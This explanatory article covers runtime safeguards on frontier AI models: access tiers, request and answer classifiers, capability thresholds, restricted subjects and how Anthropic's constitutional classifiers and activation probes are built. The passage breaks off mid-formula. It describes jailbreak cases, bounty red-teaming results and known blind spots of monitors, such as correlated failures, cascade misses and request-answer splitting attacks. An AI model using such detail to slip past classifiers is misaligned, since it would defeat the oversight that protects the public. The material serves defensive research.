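# Runtime safeguards for frontier AI models: classifiers, identity checks, trusted access and restricted subjects

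## What the safeguards protect against and how they fit together

A runtime safeguard is a protection that acts while an artificial intelligence (AI) model is in use, unlike safety training, which shapes the model's behaviour beforehand. Companies that offer frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, check who holds an account, screen requests and answers automatically, and review how accounts behave over days or weeks. These safeguards protect against misuse, where a person wants the model's help with something harmful, rather than against a model that misbehaves of its own accord. Most of the effort in 2025 and 2026 went into cybersecurity and biology, two fields in which the models had become useful to experts and therefore potentially to attackers.

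### Dual use, uplift and jailbreaks

Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, which means that the same knowledge or task can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A security team looking for vulnerabilities in its company's software to repair them may send a model the same request, word for word, as an intruder looking for them to break in. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about its flagship public model of mid-2026, gives two examples from biology. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

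Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. An answer may look alarming yet provide no uplift. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The safeguards had failed, but an attacker would have gained almost nothing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, several of them from competitors, which makes the claim easier to check.

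The biological evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was tiny, no pair worked without the model for comparison, and the time saved is the graders' guess. Even so, the result shows the kind of uplift that worries biosecurity experts most, where a model substitutes for scarce expertise.

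Anthropic separates two biological dangers in the same document. A model might help people with basic technical training make known weapons, or help a well-resourced team develop new ones. The company treats Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known weapons. It judges that the model falls short of its threshold for new ones, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak yields only answers that are probably harmless and that the company blocks as a precaution. Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in cybersecurity in this category. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. In biology, an attempt may need no technical trick, since a skilled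 attacker can present dangerous work as ordinary research. The disguise is plausible because the work is dual use, with both legitimate and harmful applications.

### Why developers do not rely on trained refusals alone

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes this training as the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. As a result, separate monitors on requests and answers have become standard for frontier models.

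One weakness of refusals is that they can depend on how a request is worded. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) reworded 647 harmful requests without changing their intent. Google's Gemma 4 refused some versions and answered others, and most of those answers were harmful.

A separate monitor can also check each request, but it may be least effective on the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Karne tested seven such monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless requests, and found that they caught the requests Gemma refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as the requests it answered. Two checks that each miss one harmful request in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their failures are unrelated. In Karne's tests the failures were related, and adding a second monitor barely helped at the same rate of false alarms. These were research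 monitors and publicly available ones, so a company's private system may do better, and further training closed much of the gap for one monitor. Still, the number of layers in a system is poor evidence of its strength unless someone has measured how often the layers fail together.

Runtime safeguards also have two practical advantages over training. First, they are quicker to change. Within about two weeks of learning of the Amazon technique, Anthropic had trained a new screening system that blocks it in more than 99% of cases, though with more false alarms in routine coding. Retraining the main model would have taken far more work and risked side effects elsewhere. Second, a company can relax a separate safeguard for one customer while leaving it in place for everyone else, which is hard to do with behavior trained into the model.

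### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to check a widely used software library for security flaws and to write code proving that an intruder could exploit one.

The first layer is the account, which shows the provider whether a request comes from a member of the public or from an organisation it has vetted. The account's access tier determines which safeguards apply. Only this layer uses evidence about the person from outside the conversation, such as an employer or a verified name. This engineer has an ordinary account, so all the safeguards apply.

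Next, a classifier screens the request. A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks whether a request or answer falls in a restricted category. It runs separately from the main model and screens the request before the model answers, so wording that would persuade the model to comply must still pass the classifier. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard of protection for AI models, notes that a user can spread a harmful purpose over several messages, so the classifier should also read the earlier conversation.

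Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building rival frontier models, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. The engineer's request would very probably trigger the cybersecurity classifier. At the June launch, Anthropic's own apps would then have notified the user and passed the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, a step called fallback. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal and a reason, unless they have switched fallback on.

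If the classifier misses the request, the model may still decline it because of its training. The model is the most capable system that processes the request, so it can interpret technical detail that a small classifier might not. It also evaluates the request while working out an answer. Some developers add a detector that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that such a detector can be harder to fool than a text filter because it draws on the model's own processing of the answer.

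Once the model has written an answer, a classifier can screen it. An innocent-looking request may produce a dangerous answer, which can't be seen until the model has written it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested a design in which a classifier sorted incoming requests and passed those it considered safe to the model with no further defence. Those requests accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on the design.

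The last layer is review after the conversation has ended. Reviewers and automated tools look for patterns across many requests and accounts that a check on a single exchange would miss. For example, hundreds of related requests to test a software library might be suspicious if they come from newly opened accounts, even though one such request would be unremarkable. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default, partly to find attacks of this kind. This review happens too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can lead to an account losing access and provide examples for improving classifiers.

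The earlier layers give the review time to work. In its June launch announcement, Anthropic said it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Its stated goal was to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model, two products

That launch shows that safeguards can distinguish one product from another. In April 2026 Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a successor in two forms, Fable 5 for the general public with the new classifiers in place, and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Both had the same underlying model and the same price. Fable 5 automatically passed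 certain requests to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. In cybersecurity, Fable did far worse than Mythos. It made no progress in Anthropic's offensive hacking tests when it was set to block flagged requests outright. Those tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards, so they measure how much offensive hacking the classifiers catch but provide little evidence of how well the classifiers resist evasion.

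Anthropic could also remove some safeguards and keep others. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep the cybersecurity ones, in effect creating a third product from the same model. In August it changed a product already on sale by retraining Fable 5's biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. This made the product noticeably more helpful for health questions, although questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

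Anthropic has kept this arrangement since the original pair of models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes two forms of one model with different levels of safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) treated the adjusted safeguards as part of the release, alongside the gains in capability, and suggested that this could become the usual pattern. The current versions, announced on 9 November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), keep the split. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these system cards at length, writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

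Organisations can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, whereas Mythos 5 was initially offered to selected partners. For public users, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page states that most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

How much the safeguards reduce a model's usefulness depends heavily on the work, so a biochemist and an accountant could pay the same price for Fable 5.2 and get quite different value from it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards are triggered. The page gives only the Mythos score for cybersecurity and protein design.

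### Open, verified and closed access

Three terms describe who can reach a capability:

- Open access lets anyone use it, through a company's service or by downloading the model.
- Verified access limits it to people and organisations that the developer has checked.
- Closed access keeps it within the developer and a few partners of its choosing.

The terms fit capabilities better than whole models. Claude Mythos Preview was closed in April, while the model behind the 5.2 pair is open for accountancy but verified for advanced virology.

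Every layer in the engineer's story depends on the provider running the model on computers it controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and run it themselves. The developer then has no account to check, no record of use to review and no way to recall the copy. It may publish a classifier with the model, but users can leave it off. Trained refusals are built into the parameters, but users can weaken them with further training. A business that hosts an open-weight model can screen its own customers' use, but not anyone else's.

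Someone who stole a model's parameters could run it without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic's system card for the June pair says that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the parameters. Distillation is slower but could have a similar result. A competitor that trained its own model on enough of Fable's answers could release some of Fable's abilities without safeguards, so Anthropic uses a classifier to detect attempts.

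## Deciding which subjects and tasks to restrict

Before building a classifier, a developer has to decide what the classifier should detect. The developer usually names the attackers it is worried about, measures what the model would add to their abilities, compares this with what existing tools offer them, and then writes a rule about which requests to block. Tests can inform the first three steps, but writing the rule requires a judgement about how much legitimate work to block.

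### Naming the attackers and choosing a baseline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes different attackers for known and new biological weapons. For known weapons, it gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes.

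How much a developer has to block depends on which attackers it wants to stop. Someone with basic training needs a lot of guidance, and many of their questions will point to a recognised weapon. A well-funded team may only need help with a research step that looks like ordinary biology. For years Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because it had become concerned about well-resourced attackers and because models could now do more real scientific work.

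Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it was still applying in September 2026, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that these criteria cover only specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. The objection is fair, but a classifier needs a defined target, so developers have to look for unforeseen misuse in other ways, such as reviewing accounts.

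A harm is "net new" if an attacker could not cause it without frontier AI, using only tools like those available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is similar, but its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from arguing that each model adds little to the previous one when the combined increase is large. But it can also lead a developer to block help that attackers can now get elsewhere.

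A fixed baseline helps to decide whether a field needs safeguards at all. For a particular task, it makes more sense to compare the model with its current rivals, as Anthropic did with the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find. This comparison shows whether an attacker who was blocked could get the same help from another model.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer plans to add protections. OpenAI has two, called High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI then requires adequate safeguards before release. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. Anthropic sets separate thresholds for particular dangers.

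| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human intervention | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic training. New weapons: replaces scarce experts |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | No threshold in the policy's table |
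| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

Google's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. Its September 2025 version also covered harmful manipulation, which is not among OpenAI's tracked categories.

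Crossing a threshold commits a developer to protections but does not settle exactly which requests to block. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to use classifiers, grant exemptions to trusted users and keep searching for jailbreaks. For new weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. In its system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the new-weapons threshold, but it applied the wider restrictions anyway because it was not certain of that judgement.

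In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) rated the company's existing cybersecurity models High under its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach Critical. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't describe those safeguards, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out.

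OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused some training for two weeks because of early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It also promises changes to the framework. Two days after the Critical rating, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. The threshold evidently affected OpenAI's decisions, but the 2025 text gives outsiders no standard for judging whether those protections were sufficient.

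Developers can also change the thresholds they write. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new weapons on 26 May, two weeks before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said the new wording better matched the threat that concerned it, and that may well be true. But the company also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether the model had crossed it.

### The virus-shell test

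Anthropic cited a test involving adeno-associated viruses as part of its evidence for blocking most biology requests on Fable 5. Gene therapies use these harmless viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. Developers alter the virus's outer protein shell, but many altered shells fail to assemble. A model that can predict which ones will work could save a lot of laboratory time, but that ability would also help someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

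The version of the test in Anthropic's 5.1 system card used 1,000 unpublished altered shell sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, so the model could not have memorised the answers. For each sequence, the model estimated the probability that the shell would assemble correctly. It had 24 hours, one high-end processor and no internet access, and it could submit its predictions only once. The score measured how often the model rated a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

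Anthropic ran the test under several conditions. In one, the model had only its own reasoning and general knowledge. In another, it could use ESM-2, an AI system trained on protein sequences. In three more, it could train its own protein model on different sets of public data. Each Claude model made eight attempts in each condition. Anthropic considered a result notable if a model relying on reasoning alone beat a simple application of ESM-2. Mythos 5.1 did so, and it outscored every other model tested in that condition. Mythos 5 had also outperformed specialised protein models in June, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task.

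This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can do a useful piece of virus engineering, but much weaker evidence about weapons. The model predicted whether existing designs would work and did not have to design a shell itself. Anthropic calls assembly the simplest trait to predict and describes the ability to predict it as necessary but insufficient for designing new viral shells. An attacker would also have to produce the virus, confirm that it worked and spread it. The test had no human comparison group, and a simple application of ESM-2 is a weaker baseline than the best a skilled team could do with existing tools.

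The results also don't explain why Anthropic restricts Fable more than its other models. Claude Opus 5, which answers many of the biology requests that Fable's classifiers block, scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1 in two of the five conditions.

That evidence is mixed. Biologists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1, stripped of its safety training, gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4. A 2 means the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields, while a 4 means its insights were comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic also repeated its crop-disease exercise with five biologists. This time the specialists did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have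 been impossible without the model.

The testers also found that the model made overoptimistic plans, guessed at quantities and sometimes got the scale wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew the field were more likely to notice these mistakes. The mistakes therefore probably reduce the uplift to novices, who need the most help and are least able to check it. Someone with relevant training could get more out of the same model, which supports Anthropic's concern about well-resourced teams.

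### Sorting tasks into prohibited, dual-use and harmless

Once a developer decides that a field needs safeguards, it has to sort the tasks in that field. Some are harmful whoever asks, some are harmless, and others are dual-use, meaning that whether they are harmful depends on who is asking and why.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists activities that the company prohibits even for its most trusted cybersecurity customers:

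- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that others can't use it
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Most of these describe a harmful purpose or result. Techniques are harder to prohibit outright, because a company may hire testers to break into its systems with the same methods criminals use. Harmless tasks such as reviewing code, fixing known problems and sorting security alerts require no verification.

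Most of the difficulty lies in between. Any user can have Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable text of a program. The model still blocks requests to develop exploits, which are working methods of attacking a system through a vulnerability. Vetted teams whose core work is offensive testing can apply for help with exploit development.

The distinction makes sense because a defender can often repair a flaw without building a working attack, whereas an intruder needs one. A company also has the source code of its own products, which outsiders often lack. But attackers can read open-source software too, and Fable 5.1 will search it for flaws on their behalf.

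The rule only partly helps an engineer checking their own company's code. Fable can look for flaws without first working out who owns the code. But the engineer may then want to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix urgently, and a working exploit is the most convincing proof. One of OpenAI's tests of vulnerability reports gives models credit for producing a working demonstration. Under the rule, someone who asks Fable 5.1 for both a security review and an exploit should get only the review, even if both requests are legitimate.

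OpenAI similarly restricts help with advanced attack techniques. It tested its models on requests such as bypassing a login system or combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. It completed only 2.0% when OpenAI removed the separate safeguards for approved defenders, so its trained refusals alone were enough to block almost all the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often and offered only to approved users, completed 95.0%.

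Biology is harder to divide in this way. A rule against growing dangerous viruses would block work on live vaccines, and if it made an exception for vaccines, attackers could claim to be making one. The snake-venom research behind captopril raises the same problem. A patient's question about the drug's side effects is harmless, and a request for help poisoning someone is clearly prohibited. But isolating toxic components of the venom is dual-use, and more detail about the procedure won't reveal the researcher's intentions.

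For this reason, Anthropic kept dual-use research restricted when it narrowed Fable's biology block in August. Sorting requests more accurately can help the patient, but the vaccine maker and the drug researcher need a way to show who they are.

### Restricting a whole subject or particular tasks

A broad rule is quicker to introduce than a narrow one and gives attackers less room to disguise their purpose. If a model blocks nearly all biology, an attacker gains little by presenting a request as vaccine research. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with this kind of block, and estimates that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. But the block also left students, patients and doctors with a weaker model for questions that posed almost no risk.

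Restricting particular tasks takes more work than blocking a whole subject. To narrow the biology block, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Every exception also gives attackers another legitimate purpose to fake.

Whether to restrict a whole subject or only certain tasks depends on how bad a mistake could be and how much ordinary work the rule would block. A biological attack could kill an enormous number of people and may be impossible to undo, which justifies a broad restriction for a time, even if it blocks a lot of legitimate work. Software companies can often repair a vulnerability after someone finds it. Programming is also one of the main uses of these models, and security is part of ordinary programming, so banning all security topics would make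 a model much less useful to developers.

Restricting particular tasks still hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. Delaying that work can leave systems open to attack, so blocking more requests is not always safer.

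A developer can also restrict what users receive from the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific result, such as a security alert or a patch that repairs a flaw. For example, Anthropic offers all its enterprise customers Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest patches.

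This approach works well when the useful result is less dangerous than the ability that produced it. Even then, a software patch can reveal the flaw it repairs to anyone who studies it. The approach would help less with designing new proteins, because the design a drug company wants is also what a malicious user could misuse.

### Restrictions that also protect the company

Fable 5 also restricts distillation and help with building rival frontier models. There is a safety argument for both restrictions, but they also protect Anthropic from competitors. The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, called distillation "the odd one out" among the subjects Fable's classifiers cover.

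Distillation differs from the other subjects because a competitor could train a model on thousands of answers about mathematics or programming, none of them harmful on its own. Anthropic says it has detected large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries, and it is concerned that such a copy could lack adequate safeguards.

How much danger this prevents depends on what a copy could learn. If Fable's classifiers work, its public answers contain little advanced biology or offensive hacking for another model to imitate. But a copy could still learn general reasoning and programming skills that make it better at biology and hacking, particularly after further training. So the safety argument is plausible, though weaker for Fable than for Mythos. Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its model, even if the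 copy were safe.

The argument for restricting AI development is that faster progress could bring all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic's policy warns that automated AI research could make the threats it describes develop very quickly. OpenAI's framework adds that progress could outpace the company's ability to oversee its models and keep them under human control.

Neither framework clearly calls for blocking public users at current ability levels. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was much less capable than the company's own researchers and had not crossed the threshold for automated research. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement requires the company to secure its models but, unlike its High thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, doesn't require safeguards against misuse by customers.

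A restriction on building frontier models directly affects Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic could reply that it also restricts biology before the model crosses the new-weapons threshold, but it doesn't compete with people who make biological weapons. If the danger is faster AI progress, Anthropic also contributed to it by using Mythos 5.1 extensively in its own research before releasing it. The restriction would be easier to defend on safety grounds if Anthropic published evidence of how much the model helps outside developers and exempted those with comparable safeguards.

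## Building classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer that has decided which tasks to restrict needs software to apply that decision across millions of conversations. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of how to build it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the company's first design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes its replacement. Both papers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the method should work for any subject that a developer can describe in writing.

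The simplest classifier is an existing language model instructed to judge each request. Sharma and colleagues tried three versions of this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers they trained for the job stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run.

### Writing the rules and generating examples

Building a classifier starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and allow. In the paper's example for chemical weapons, the restricted list covers making, acquiring and dispersing the chemicals that an international treaty controls most tightly. The permitted list includes common medicines, school chemistry and water purification. It also includes Ponzi schemes and ransomware, which are harmful but should be handled by other safeguards, because this classifier only has to detect chemical weapons.

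The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one, because a classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry may flag all chemistry. When the team left out the permitted list, the classifiers became less robust. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity rule would fit the same format, with searching source code for flaws permitted and writing exploits restricted.

Next, the developer needs many examples. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category and then answers them, and another model removes any refusals. The team varies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. A model given descriptions of those techniques also generates new attacks. Anthropic got extra harmless examples from paid contractors, not from its customers' conversations.

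More examples and more kinds of variation both improved the classifiers. Poor examples could make them worse, so the paper recommends checking that each invented attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model.

A developer can respond to a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real attacks. But the classifier gets no examples of a danger nobody thought to write down. Generated requests also only approximate how customers write, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data closer to real traffic.

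### Training the classifiers and running them on live answers

In the 2025 design, one classifier screens requests and another screens answers. The request classifier is a language model that reads the whole request and labels it harmful or harmless before the main model replies.

Screening answers is harder because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. The answer classifier produces a score after every token, which is a word or a fragment of one, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the developer's threshold. Because the training labels apply to whole answers, the classifier learns to predict from the part written so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. Training penalises the gap between this prediction and the answer's label at every token.

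In deployment, a single high score permanently stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore shifted the penalty gradually during training, from each token's score to the highest score so far. Using the highest score matches deployment better, but it can make training unstable because the classifier learns from only one token in each answer.

Stopping an answer partway through can still be too late. The team checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and found that in 1.17% of them, the user would have seen harmful material before the system stopped the answer. Faults in the surrounding software can have the same effect. During one exercise, an error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

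### Results from two versions of the first design

The best-known results in the 2025 paper come from two systems. One was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which human attackers tested. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about weapons, and together they spent more than 3,000 hours trying.

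A language model graded each answer against a checklist of what an unprotected model had provided. None of the 113 reports reached half the unprotected model's score on each of the ten questions, but nine did so on more than six. Some high-scoring reports exploited the grading, since a very long answer can earn points without being very useful.

The exercise showed that classifiers could withstand sustained attack, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, which would make it useless as a product.

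The team then built a practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer permitted list and new thresholds. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that automated attacks about chemical weapons succeeded 4.4% of the time against this version, down from 86% against trained refusals alone. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The summary also mentions a universal jailbreak, not reported in the 2025 paper, that someone found through a bounty programme for this first generation of classifiers.

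Sharma and colleagues used a calculation to argue that even partial protection can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose building a weapon takes 50 steps, and an attacker with full help from a model completes each one 95% of the time. The chance of completing all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Now suppose safeguards leave the attacker with full help on 60% of steps and partial help on the rest, and the attacker completes a step with partial help half the time. The average success rate per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 to about two in a million.

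The paper presents this calculation as an illustration, and the result depends on an attacker having only one try at each step. Someone who can notice a failure and ask again will do far better. The calculation is more convincing when the attacker is a novice, who often can't tell which step went wrong.

### Judging the answer together with the request

When Anthropic tested the 2025 design further, attackers found ways to make the request and the answer look harmless unless they were read together. These attacks often made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's capability even less.

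Cunningham and colleagues solved this with an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the request first, then rereads the answer as it grows. They found that their existing request classifier could do this without special training. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read the answers as well.

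Anthropic tested each new design by paying people to try to get past it and obtain answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer on that question's checklist. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and one that succeeded on all eight counted as a universal jailbreak. An attack that succeeded on seven was therefore not universal, though it might still be very useful to a real attacker.

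Attackers found four universal jailbreaks against the old pair of classifiers, after a self-reported average of 27 hours' work. They found one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

An exchange classifier still sees only one conversation, so it can't replace the review of accounts over time.

### Using a cheap classifier to decide when to run an expensive one

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running a large classifier on every exchange wastes most of the computing. A cascade runs a small classifier on everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

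The average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units, or 57% less than running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so making the large one more efficient would save little. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the earlier exchange classifier, partly because Anthropic had also switched to newer models and improved the software that ran them.

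In a cascade, the second stage never checks a harmful exchange that the first stage misses, so even a very accurate second stage can't correct the error. The formula doesn't show this weakness. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in its internal collection. This protects well against attacks that resemble those in the collection, but less reliably against new ones.

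### Reading the model's activations with a probe

The next saving came from replacing the small classifier with something that costs almost nothing. For each token, a linear probe multiplies each of the main model's internal activations by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. (The e in the second line is the mathematical constant, not the escalation rate.) The function σ, called a sigmoid, turns the sum into a probability of harm. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95.

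A single odd token can produce a very high score, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average of the last 16 sums:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token has a sum of 8 and the 15 before it each have a sum of −2. That token alone would give a probability above 0.999, but the average over all 16 tokens is −1.375, which gives a probability of about 0.20. The live system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

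Training also gives the most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. Harmful answers often have harmless openings, so weighting every token equally would train the probe to flag openings that also appear in innocent answers. In the team's tests, smoothing and weighting each helped, and combining them worked best. Using activations from every layer of the model also worked better than using only some layers.

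The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the paper estimates that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate language model would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe beat the small classifier and almost matched the large one, but it also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The attackers in these recordings could not adapt to the probe, so the comparison probably overstates its performance.

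The probe was especially useful when combined with the large classifier. Their errors were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and together they stopped more attacks than a pair of ordinary classifiers that took more compute to run. Karne's tests had shown that a second monitor adds little when it misses the same requests as the first. Anthropic's result suggests choosing a second monitor that uses different evidence from the first, even if it is weaker on its own.

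### The combined system and its results

In the final design, a probe reads every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

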